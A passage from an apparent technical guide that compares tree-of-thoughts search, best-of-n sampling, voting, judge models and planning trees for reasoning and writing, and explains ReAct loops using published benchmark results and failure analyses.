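Running the program made a bigger difference on the database questions than moving to GPT-4. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had misjudged and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that wouldn't run.

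Even with the improved GPT-3.5 evaluator, the tree had no clear advantage over best of n. On Spider, the tree got 66.0% of the questions right and best of n got 67.0%. On Bird, the scores were 22.7% and 22.3%, but the tree took 263 seconds per question and best of n took 18. Most of the extra time went on completing partial programs before scoring them, because the models struggled to judge unfinished ones. With a perfect evaluator, the tree did better than best of n on Spider, scoring 76.2% against 71.0%.

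The two papers are compatible. In the Game of 24, the evaluator only has to judge whether up to three numbers can make 24, and the search keeps a good state if it ranks among the best five. The search that Chen and colleagues used always extended the partial program with the highest score, so one overrated program could dominate the search. Their 90% threshold is therefore a rough guide for searches of that kind. They used models from 2023, and newer evaluators may well pass the threshold on more tasks.

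Similar evidence comes from models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that beam search matched best of n on two easier sets of mathematics problems but fell behind on a harder one. The paper suggests that noisy early scores led the search to drop good paths.

### When a larger budget doesn't help

Tree search can also waste its budget. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) trained one evaluator and used it for both Monte Carlo tree search and best of 32, so the evaluator's quality can't explain the difference in their results. The model was a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023.

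On the Game of 24, best-of-32 sampling solved 54% of problems with about 2,500 tokens, while tree search solved 84% with 2,000 to 4,000. On GSM8K, best-of-32 sampling solved 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. Tree search solved 56.0% with no more than 2,000 tokens and 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000, but only 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000, because it kept returning to a few steps that looked good early and neglected the others.

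Ugadiarov and colleagues fixed this mainly with a rule called sequential halving. Suppose there are 8 candidate steps and enough budget for 24 trial runs. In three rounds of 8 runs, the program tries all eight candidates once, the best four twice more, and the best two four times more, then picks the best one. With this rule and a change to how the search samples candidates, accuracy at the largest budget was 58.4%. That is still only five points above best of 32, and it took about five times as many tokens.

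Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, studied how two other tree searches use tokens. They ran Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on Math500, a set of 500 harder problems, with budgets of 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 output tokens per problem.

The first method, DPTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search and needs many trial runs before its scores become reliable. On Math500 with a 3,000-token budget, it produced no complete answer for 71% of problems with the smaller model and 74% with the larger one. With 10,000 tokens, these figures fell to 29% and 31%, and the smaller model's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

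The second method, SSDP, merges thoughts with similar meanings and permanently discards the unexplored continuations of any thought it merges into another. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, it reached an answer on more than two thirds of the Math500 problems. But it used only about 2,000 tokens on average whatever its budget, because it ran out of states to extend. The problem was worst for the smaller model on GSM8K, where 1,308 of 1,319 searches ran out of states at the lowest budget and accuracy was about 24%. Mahila and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents different thoughts too similarly, so a fixed similarity threshold merges thoughts that should stay separate.

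A developer should therefore record why each search stopped. A larger token budget may help if most searches run out of tokens, but not if they run out of states. Mahila and colleagues didn't compare either tree with a single chain or best of n, so their figures can't show whether either tree was worth using.

### Trees around reasoning models

A reasoning model already tries alternatives within its chain, which leaves less for an outside search to add. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared beam search with majority voting over eight chains on the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It reports both methods for five reasoning models on four test sets. Voting won 17 of the 20 comparisons, beam search won two and one was a tie.

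For one of the models, QwQ-32B, voting and beam search used almost the same number of tokens, about 106,000 per question. Voting scored 83.3% on the 2024 AIME and beam search scored 76.7%. On the second 2025 AIME exam, the scores were 86.7% and 60.0%, though that exam has only 15 problems. Widening the beam lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

This is indirect evidence about trees of thoughts, however, because the beam search had no separate evaluator. It kept the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, so it would also keep a confident mistake that a good evaluator might have removed.

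The same experiments offer some evidence on whether to use one longer chain instead. Agarwal and colleagues split each model's chains into short and long ones. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long chains and 22% of its short ones, but DeepSeek-R1 did better with short chains (61%) than with long ones (48%). These chains differed in length by chance, so the figures don't show the effect of forcing a model to write more, but they suggest that extra length doesn't reliably help. When the budget is large, Agarwal and colleagues recommend voting over many chains for every kind of model they tested.

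Some commercial models have a parallel thinking mode, which also runs several lines of reasoning for one request. A tree run outside the model would have to beat this mode as well. Of these tests, voting over long chains is the most similar to it.

Search is better suited to puzzles with many possible moves. *LLM-First Search* (2025) compared several searches on Sudoku and on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with other targets. With GPT-4o, a breadth-first tree of thoughts solved 82% of the easiest Countdown problems, 9% of the middle level and none of the hardest. The other searches solved all the easiest problems and between 49% and 63% of the middle level. The paper attributes the gap on the easiest problems to the breadth-first tree's inability to backtrack. A search guided by the model itself did best on the harder levels, and its results improved more than those of Monte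 Carlo tree search when the reasoning model o3-mini replaced GPT-4o. So a reasoning model can benefit from the right kind of search, but comparing only searches can't show whether one long chain would have done as well.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, conclude from a survey of the field that search is worthwhile when something can reliably check the final answer, such as a numerical checker or a program's unit tests. They report typical gains of 10–40% over a single greedy attempt on such tasks. A single attempt uses much less compute than a search, so the gain over independent attempts using the same total compute is probably smaller. They found that search usually adds little to open-ended writing, which has no definite right answer.

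A tree may also let a small model replace a large one. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with beam search and a trained step scorer roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems. Whether this saves computation depends on how many tokens the small model generates. Wei and colleagues approximate the computation as 2 × parameters × tokens for the generator, plus the same product for the evaluator, plus the computation for any final check. If the evaluator also has 3 billion parameters and processes every token the generator produces, the two small models use as much computation as a single answer from the large model when the generator produces about 5.3 times as many tokens, ignoring the final check, and many trees produce far more.

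Together, these results favour an outside tree when single attempts usually fail, mistakes can be spotted early and a program can check partial or finished work. Constraint puzzles, database queries and code with tests are the most likely to meet these conditions. For a question that a current reasoning model usually gets right, a single chain or a vote over several chains is the better default.

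### A test to run before building one

The following test needs about 100 problems of the kind the tree would face, with known answers.

1. Run one chain on each problem, with a reasoning model if one is available. If it gets nearly all of them right, stop here.
2. Estimate what a tree would cost per problem and spend that amount on independent attempts. Record how often at least one attempt is right, and how often the vote or judge returns a right one. If the first figure is high and the second is low, the selection is at fault, and a tree with the same evaluator would probably inherit the problem. If both are low, a tree may help. As Cai and colleagues point out, more sampling reduces random error but not an error that all the samples share.
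3. Give the evaluator pairs of unfinished solutions, one that can still succeed and one that can't. If it prefers the right one less than about 80% of the time, improve it first, starting with any check that code can do. At 90% or more, a tree is worth trying.
4. Build a small tree and give it the same budget as the independent attempts, counting every prompt and every evaluator call. Start with b = 1, which shows how much comes from choosing between next steps, and then widen the beam. Log whether each search stopped because it found an answer, ran out of tokens or ran out of states.
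5. Count the problems that only the tree solved and those that only the independent attempts solved. If the split is 14 to 4, two equally good methods would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. If it is 8 to 4, they would do so about 39% of the time, and the developer needs more problems before paying for the tree.

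## Using a tree to write: coherence, variety and choosing the branches

That test relies on problems with known answers, and a story, a speech or a cover letter has none. A program can check whether a passage ends with a required sentence or stays under 500 words, but not whether it is coherent or moving. Self-consistency doesn't help either, because no two drafts are the same. A tree for writing therefore relies on a model's votes, or on scores from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to rate or rank texts.

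The branches also serve a different purpose in writing. Solving a puzzle takes only one correct branch, but a writer may want several good, distinct ones to choose from.

### Five plans and five passages

In each of 100 tasks, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences. GPT-4 usually put the sentences in the right places, so the experiment measured only coherence.

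The tree had two levels and a beam width of 1. GPT-4 first wrote five short plans and voted five times on which was the most promising. It then wrote five full passages from the winning plan and voted five more times to choose the one the program returned.

For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote passages directly and with a CoT prompt to make one plan and then write the passage. GPT-4 itself scored every passage's coherence five times, from 1 to 10. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5.

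| Method | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 6.19 | 4.47 |
| Chain of thought (one plan, then the passage) | 6.93 | 5.16 |
| Tree of thoughts | 7.56 | 6.62 |

Having GPT-4 make a single plan before writing (the CoT prompt) raised its score by 0.74. Using a tree raised it by another 0.63 but cost more than four times as much as the CoT prompt. GPT-3.5 with a tree scored higher than GPT-4 writing directly.

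GPT-4 wrote the passages, voted on them and scored them, so any bias in its judgments could have inflated the tree's score. Some of the paper's authors therefore compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs, fewer than half, and the CoT passage in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur less than 2% of the time, but the readers had a stake in the result.

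### Revision did about as well

The experiment also included a simpler method, in which GPT-4 wrote a passage directly, reread it, and either declared it perfectly coherent or rewrote it, up to five times. This raised the score of the direct drafts from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's 7.56. Revising the tree's passages raised their score to 7.91.

Revision produces at most six passages, while the tree produces five passages, five plans and ten votes. Much of the tree's advantage over a single draft may therefore come from extra work on the text, whether or not it involves branching. The gains from revision and from the tree also overlap, since revision added 1.48 points to a direct draft but only 0.35 to the tree's.

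In the Game of 24, by contrast, repeated revision did far worse than the tree. Prose is easier to fix than a wrong first equation, because a writer can fix a weak transition without changing the rest. For a single coherent passage, it is probably better to have the model revise a draft first and build a tree only if the result still falls short.

The evidence for revision is incomplete, however, because the human readers compared only the CoT and tree passages, not the revised ones. GPT-4 also revised the passages for coherence, the same quality it later scored. Revision can make a passage more coherent by making it blander, and a coherence score wouldn't show the blandness.

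### Making the branches differ

Voting on five plans helps only if the plans differ. Random sampling varies the choice of tokens, so five samples may express the same idea in different words. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) replaced this random variation with choices that the developer lists in advance, such as subtopics and rhetorical structures for an argument. Each branch from a state gets a different combination of these choices.

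The program builds each level of the tree as follows.

1. A controller selects n combinations for each state. In the experiments, the controller was a ranking model that scored every combination on the menu as a possible next step. A language model that names its own choices tends to repeat the same likely one.
2. For each combination, the program writes the beginning of the next step as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's own reply. The prefill contains a line of guidance and, where the choice calls for it, the opening words of the step.
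3. The model continues from those words to the end of the step.
4. An evaluator scores the results and the program keeps the best, as in an ordinary tree of thoughts.
5. When the controller selects "finish", or the tree reaches its maximum depth, the model turns the steps on that path into a final text.

In one example, the task is to argue for a ban on single-use plastics. The controller selects the subtopic "success of existing bans" and the structure "exemplification". The program inserts a line of guidance about examining case studies and then the words "For example", and the model continues with California's ban. The model can't open the step any other way because the program has already written the opening. This requires the program to write the start of the model's reply, which many commercial services don't allow.

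Bamberger and colleagues measured variety with NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts with many acceptable answers. Creative writing is one of its four categories, and the others include matters of opinion and requests for a random choice. They used ten prompts to adjust the methods and 90 to test them. Each method gave eight responses to a prompt, and a trained classifier grouped together the responses that a user would find redundant. The variety score is the number of groups, from 1 to 8. The menu for STATe-of-Thoughts (STATe) had five personality traits and five audience ages, for 25 combinations.

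The table shows the scores for Qwen3-30B, an open model, at three temperatures. A higher temperature makes sampling pick unlikely tokens more often.

| Method | Temperature 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 1.68 | 1.98 | 2.41 |
| Tree of thoughts | 1.97 | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Chain of thought | 2.31 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| Chain of thought, menu shown in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
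| STATe | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.94 |

Eight branches of an ordinary tree gave two or three distinct responses, fewer than eight independent chains did, possibly because the chains contained about three times as much reasoning and so had more room to diverge. The trees were one step deep and the program returned all eight outputs, so these figures describe branching without selection. A deeper tree might give even less variety, because its branches share their early steps.

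STATe produced more variety at the lowest temperature than any other method in the table did at the highest. It also came first with all seven open models tested, although its lead over the next best method at the middle temperature ranged from 5% to 37%.

Bamberger and colleagues credit the prefill, since showing the menu in the prompt helped much less. But the two setups also differed in how combinations were chosen. With the whole menu in the prompt, the model made its own choice for each sample, whereas STATe assigned each branch its own combination. An ordinary prompt can assign combinations too, for example by asking for one version for teenagers and another for pensioners. Testing that would show how much of the gain needs prefill, and anyone can try it by hand.

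A judge model also rated STATe's responses highest for quality, at 3.73 against 3.23 for the next best method at temperature 1.0. This result is harder to interpret because the score may partly reflect variety. Every method's quality score rose with temperature, as its variety did, which is odd because the judge was supposed to rate each response separately.

STATe and the ordinary tree each processed roughly 11,500 tokens per prompt, but STATe took 13.5 seconds and the tree took 3.2. The difference was mainly due to the controller, which also needed a second graphics processor.

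Varied drafts can show people options they wouldn't have asked for. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 writers style sliders based on differences among a model's drafts, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to request the same changes.

### Whether the choices reach the final text

A menu gives a user control only if the text follows the choices made from it. Bamberger and colleagues generated 1,000 arguments for the plastics ban, each built from three steps with an assigned structure and subtopic. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, answered 13 yes-or-no questions about each argument. Six were about the separate steps and seven about the finished text, which the judge saw without the steps.

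They repeated the test with three instructions for the final rewrite. The strict instruction is to copy the steps nearly word for word, adding only transitions and a short introduction or conclusion. The second allows light rephrasing, and the third lets the model reorganize the material freely as long as it keeps the ideas. The table gives the percentage of checks passed.

| Check | Strict copy | Light rephrasing | Free reorganization |
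| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step follows its structure | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Step covers its subtopic | 87.8 | 74.4 | 86.4 |
| Final text contains the structure | 96.2 | 67.1 | 63.4 |
| Final text covers the subtopic | 93.5 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Final text keeps the order | 87.9 | 64.7 | 80.0 |

The 99.7% was almost guaranteed, because the program had written the opening words and the judge's prompt listed them. The subtopics were set only by the line of guidance, and steps followed them less often. With the strict copy, the finished text did better on subtopics than the individual steps did, probably because a subtopic missing from its own step can appear in another.

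The strict copy keeps the user's choices but can read stiffly, like a list of claims joined by connecting words. Free reorganization produced smoother text and kept nearly all the subtopics, but it lost more than a third of the assigned structures. A user who cares mainly about what the text covers can therefore let the model rewrite freely, while one who cares how each point is made has to accept stiffer prose or polish it by hand.

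Light rephrasing preserved the order least often, although it would be expected to rank between the other two instructions. Part of this shortfall arose before the rewrite, because its steps already covered fewer of their subtopics. Bamberger and colleagues say the difference between the two looser instructions needs more investigation.

When general subtopics such as "ethical principles" replaced specific ones such as "marine ecosystem destruction", the share of steps that covered their subtopic fell from 87.8% to 49.8%. The share was 2.7% for "justice and fairness", while the lowest for any specific subtopic was 75.3%. Part of the drop may come from the checking, since it is hard to judge whether a paragraph about plastic waste is also about fairness. Even with general subtopics, 96.9% of steps followed the chosen structure.

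These percentages don't measure control, because they aren't compared with results from arguments written without intervention. An argument for banning plastics is likely to mention harm to the oceans anyway. If 80% of arguments did so without being told, a pass rate of 93.5% would amount to only 13.5 percentage points of control. The effect on structure is probably larger, since few arguments would happen to use three assigned structures. Measuring control would require generating arguments with no assigned choices and running the same 13 checks on them.

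### Finding out which choices work

STATe also records the choices behind every text, so a developer can look for combinations that tend to score well. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments on each of five topics and had judge models compare them in pairs. A statistical model predicted an argument's rank better when its inputs included the order and pairing of the choices than when they included only which choices had appeared.

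For the plastics topic, they then used the model to pick promising sequences that the search hadn't tried. Arguments from these sequences won 78.7% of comparisons with arguments from random sequences, and 68.0% with the top 5% of the original arguments. They compared only arguments of similar length, because judge models tend to favour longer texts.

The analysis finds associations between choices and scores, but it can't establish that a given choice caused a better score. It also reflects the judge's preferences. GPT-5-mini produced the rankings for the plastics topic, so the result is useful to a writer only if readers share its preferences.

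### How far a judge model matches readers

To check this, Bamberger and colleagues recruited 288 people. Each person read ten pairs of arguments, drawn from a pool of 50, and chose the better argument in each. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72% of the pairs. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time.

The judge represented the group about as well as one typical reader, or slightly better. The two figures measure different things, so the 16-point gap between them isn't the judge's lead over a person. Suppose the same share m of readers prefers the more popular argument in every pair. Two random readers then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Setting this to 0.56 gives m = 0.67, so a typical reader would side with the majority about 67% of the time, or less often if some pairs divide readers more than others.

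That is an easy standard to meet when readers are so divided. Under the same assumption, the judge's choice would match a particular reader's about 58% of the time (0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33). With only 50 pairs, the true rate of agreement with the majority could plausibly be from just under 60% to just over 80%.

Fiction seems to be harder to judge. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares ratings of 200 short stories by human readers and by one large open model acting as judge. People wrote half of the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. Neither the readers nor the judge was told which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, readers gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, which is no clear difference. The judge gave the human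 stories 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

This judge would be useless as the evaluator in a tree. A model writes all the branches, and if the judge gives them all the top score, the choice between them is arbitrary.

The judge did vary its scores for the human stories, but they had little to do with the readers' scores. The rank correlation between them (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and 0.31, the highest, for elaboration, or amount of detail. The judge's creativity scores followed elaboration most closely, whereas readers' creativity scores followed novelty, originality and surprise. A search guided by such a judge could lead to detailed, predictable stories. However, Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and others may do better.

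Asking for a comparison avoids some of this, because a judge that votes has to pick one candidate even when it would give all of them full marks. Bamberger and colleagues also observed that judges asked for ratings tend to give every good candidate a perfect score. Their program can instead rank texts by the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a text is strong, or by the results of many pairwise comparisons.

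How well models judge writing also depends on the question. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study of psychological depth in stories, in which models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average and at 0.68 for empathy. In another study, three older models' ratings on a test of creative writing had almost no correlation with experts' ratings. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

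The choice of readers also matters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the summary ratings of two judge models and a group of crowd workers with those of experts. Both judges agreed with the experts more than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, the judges and the crowd workers all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. But simple predictors trained on the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, agreed with the experts on fluency fairly well, at 0.42 to 0.60, so the activations contained information about fluency that the judges' written scores didn't reflect.

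Before relying on a judge, a developer can collect about 50 pairs of branches, ask several intended readers to choose from each pair, and compare the judge's choices with theirs. The developer should also record how often the readers agree with one another. If they are evenly split, no judge can predict what a given reader will like, and the program should show the user several branches instead of choosing one.

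### Planning stories and reports

Longer texts depend more on planning, and most of the evidence on them concerns a different kind of tree, the planning tree. Its branches are parts of one text, such as chapters and scenes, and the program writes all of them instead of choosing among them.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outlining*, compared three ways of writing 2,000-word stories with the same base model. The first was a direct prompt. The second, Agents' Room, plans the conflict, characters, setting and plot, then writes the story in five parts. The third, their own, splits the task into smaller tasks, labels each as planning or writing, and carries each out as soon as it can. It can therefore plan later parts after writing earlier ones.

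Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the stories in pairs. It judged each pair 14 times, seven in each order, because judges can favour a text for its position. A statistical model turned the results into scores. The ratio of two methods' scores estimates how many comparisons one wins for each it loses to the other, ignoring ties.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 0.27 | 0.03 |
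| Outline first (Agents' Room) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Planning during writing | 2.14 | 2.85 |
| Same system, whole plan made at the start | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Same system, tasks not labelled | 0.72 | 0.51 |

With GPT-4o, outlining first beat direct prompting by about 3 wins to 1 loss, and planning during writing beat outlining first by about 2.5 to 1. When the system had to make its whole plan at the start, it lost most of its lead over Agents' Room. Without the labels, it scored below Agents' Room, so splitting up the task wasn't enough by itself.

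The benefit of planning during writing grew with length. In a separate test on 60 prompts, it was about equal to outlining first for more than half of the 2,000-word stories, but had a larger lead at 4,000 and 8,000 words. Direct prompting couldn't produce texts that long with the models of the time.

The results for reports were similar. On 100 real requests for information, GPT-4o scored 4.79 out of 5 for depth with planning during writing, and 4.30 with STORM, a system that researches an outline and then writes section by section. With the same search tools but no recursive planning, it scored 3.74. Xiong and colleagues report clear gains in depth and breadth with DeepSeek-R1, so outside planning still helped a reasoning model.

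All these scores come from judge models. In an earlier check, the story judge's method had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgements, which is decent, but the judges could still share a bias towards elaborate text. The comparisons also use the same model and target length, but planning during writing takes more computation. They don't show whether revising a direct draft with the same amount of computation would have done as well.

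*Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) compared stories written from the same outlines. GPT-4.1 wrote 100 outlines, and a plain prompt and the paper's system each expanded all of them. The system first writes the events from each character's point of view, then uses details from those accounts in the final version. A scoring model preferred the system's story in 72 of the 100 pairs. Three raters with creative-writing experience also compared the stories without knowing their source, and the paper reports that they rated its system higher on both characterization and overall quality. The steps between outline and prose therefore seem to affect a story's quality.

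The closest evidence on searching among alternative plots comes from *COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025), which used Monte Carlo tree search with a 3-billion-parameter model to explore ways a short story could continue. The evaluator rewarded moderate surprise and penalized incoherence, and Materzok also trained the model on the plot developments that scored highest. In small tests, 67% to 77% of participants preferred the highest-rated developments to lower-rated ones. This supports the evaluator's ranking, but the tests only compared branches of the same search, so they can't show that searching beats writing an equal number of independent drafts. Materzok describes the stories' quality as modest, since even the best branch is limited by what a small model can write.

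## Building a loop of reasoning and action

Unlike a tree of thoughts, a ReAct loop can bring in facts that the model doesn't know. It takes less code than a tree search, but the builder still has to decide which actions to allow, how often the model should write a thought, when a run should end and what to do if it fails.

### A thought changes the text and nothing else

Yao and colleagues start from the usual description of an agent as a program that acts in an environment. At step t, the agent receives an observation o[t] and chooses an action a[t] from a set A, based on the context c[t] = (o[1], a[1], …, o[t−1], a[t−1], o[t]). For a language model, the context is the text so far, beginning with the question.

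ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text, each called a thought. When the model takes an action from A, the environment may change and returns an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, giving c[t+1] = (c[t], thought), so it can help only by changing what the model writes afterwards.

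Because the language space L is unlimited, a program that learned by trial and error would rarely produce a useful thought. A language model has already learned which sentences make sense, so a few examples are enough to show it what kind of thought to write.

### The Colorado question, step by step

For HotpotQA, the prompt contained six questions that people had worked through with a simple Wikipedia tool. The tool offers three actions. Search[name] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or a list of similar names if there is no such page. Lookup[text] returns the page's next sentence containing that text, like the "find" function in a browser. Finish[answer] ends the run.

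The first example is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | It was a period of mountain building in and around Colorado |
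| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look that up | Lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Search for the High Plains and find the elevation | Search[High Plains] | The name can mean either of two regions |
| 4 | The region in the United States is the one needed | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 feet in the east to 7,000 in the west |
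| 5 | That range is the answer | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The first thought divides the question into parts. The fourth deals with the ambiguity of "High Plains", which nobody could have planned for because it only appears in the third observation.

Yao and colleagues made the prompts for the competing methods from the same examples. Removing the thoughts leaves an actions-only prompt. The CoT version keeps the reasoning but has no actions or observations. It gives the same elevations as the trajectory but doesn't show where they came from, so a reader can't tell whether a figure was remembered or invented.

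For a new question, the model writes the thoughts and actions, and a program supplies the observations.

```
react(question, examples, max_steps):
    context = examples + question
    for step = 1 to max_steps:
        thought, action = model(context), cut off before "Observation"
        if action is Finish[answer]:
            return answer
        observation = run(action)
        add thought, action and observation to context
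    return fallback(question)
```

The cut-off matters because the examples show an observation after every action, so a model that keeps writing after an action will follow the pattern and make up its own search result.

### Choosing the settings

Yao and colleagues made the Wikipedia tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to search for. A better search engine would suit someone who only wants good answers. The researchers also left out dangerous actions. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and in a shopping test it couldn't make real purchases.

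How often the model should write a thought depends on the task. In the question-answering tests, it wrote one before every action. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, a task can take more than 50 actions, most of them routine, such as opening the next drawer. There the examples contained only occasional thoughts, and the model could write one at any step.

One of these tasks is to put a clean knife on a countertop. With an actions-only prompt, the model found a knife and tried to wash it without first going to the sink. The simulation returned a message that nothing happened, and the model kept revisiting the same few places until the run ended. With ReAct, the model picked up the knife, wrote that the next step was to go to the sink and clean it, and completed the task.

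More thoughts aren't necessarily better, however. Yao and colleagues also tried examples with frequent thoughts that only restated the goal and the current subgoal. Given these examples, the model kept repeating that it needed to find a clean knife, but picked up a dirty one and put it on the countertop without washing it. The best of these prompts solved 53% of the games, compared with 71% for the best ordinary ReAct prompt. The thoughts in the ordinary prompts also covered when a subgoal was complete, what came next and where an object was likely to be. Because the prompts differed in both the number and the content of their thoughts, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

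The 2022 prompts showed the model the format through solved examples, with six for HotpotQA, three for FEVER (a set of claims to check against Wikipedia) and two per prompt for ALFWorld. More examples didn't improve the question-answering results. For current models, instructions are a better starting point than examples. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends telling the model exactly when to use each tool, and warns that adding examples may make a reasoning model perform worse.

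A step limit stops a run that isn't making progress. Yao and colleagues used seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER. Among runs that ended with a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER needed all the allowed steps, so a higher limit would have helped very little. A builder can set a limit in the same way, by recording how many steps successful runs take.

When a run reaches the limit without an answer, the program can report failure or try another method. Yao and colleagues tested two rules for combining ReAct with self-consistency.

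- ReAct first: if the loop doesn't finish in time, sample chains of thought and take the most frequent answer.
- Self-consistency first: if the most frequent of n answers gets fewer than n/2 votes, run the loop, because the model probably doesn't know the answer.

### What ReAct achieved in 2022

The table shows the results for PaLM-540B. HotpotQA counts only answers that match the reference answer exactly, and FEVER counts correct verdicts.

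| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct first, then self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did slightly worse than asking the question directly. It did better on FEVER, where a claim can be false in one small detail. For example, one claim described *Reign Over Me* as an American film made in 2010. The model accepted that date with chain-of-thought prompting, but with ReAct it rejected the claim after retrieving the film's 2007 release date from Wikipedia.

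Both combinations beat either method alone on both tests, and they needed only three to five reasoning chains to match self-consistency with 21. Systems trained specifically for these tasks still scored much higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

Written thoughts made a bigger difference in the tasks that involved many actions. Yao and colleagues tested six prompts on 134 ALFWorld games.

| Method | ALFWorld games solved |
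| --- | --- |
| Actions only, best of six prompts | 45% |
| ReAct, average of six prompts | 57% |
| ReAct, best of six prompts | 71% |

The 71% figure overstates ReAct's typical performance because it comes from the best prompt, picked after seeing the results. But even the worst ReAct prompt solved 48% of the tasks, more than the best actions-only prompt.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. Across 500 shopping requests, the model bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of cases with ReAct and 30.1% with the actions-only prompt. Human experts did so in 59.6%. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. With the actions-only prompt, the model bought the first result, which cost $85. With ReAct, it compared three results, rejected the first two and bought the right item. However, its last thought before choosing the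 options named the pack of 6, and it then clicked on the pack of 16. This mismatch is a good reason to check whether the written thoughts determine the model's actions.

ReAct's performance depended heavily on the model. With smaller versions of PaLM, it was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, because a few examples weren't enough to teach them both reasoning and acting. Yao and colleagues then trained the smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, and it became the best of the four. The trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they had tried on the 540-billion-parameter model.

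### Invented facts, bad reasoning and useless searches

To find out why ReAct didn't do better on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method by hand. The table shows the incorrect answers.

| Cause of failure | Chain of thought | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error, including repetition | 16% | 47% |
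| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Answer right, but worded differently from the reference | 28% | 29% |

Leaving out the answers that only differed in wording, about two thirds of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors and one third were useless searches.

One question asked for the middle name of an actress in the musical *Hairspray* and listed nine other members of the cast. ReAct began looking up those nine one by one, starting with Harvey Fierstein and Linda Hart, instead of searching for the musical itself, which would have been the obvious move. Yao and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding partly caused the failures in which the model got stuck repeating itself. They also think that the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation makes the model's reasoning less flexible.

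The 0% for invented facts comes from only 50 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. One of the published examples also looks misclassified. ReAct was asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. It looked up Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli". Yao and colleagues counted this as a difference in wording, because the reference answer is Israeli-American. But economists usually credit the game to Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, not to Tversky, so the run seems to contain a false fact.

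Correct answers can rest on false facts too, as 6% of ReAct's and 14% of CoT's did. One question was which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first. ReAct's search for San Marco found a district of Venice, and its search for About Time found no page. The model then wrote, without a source, that *About Time* is a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco came first, and was marked correct.

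### Writing from sources

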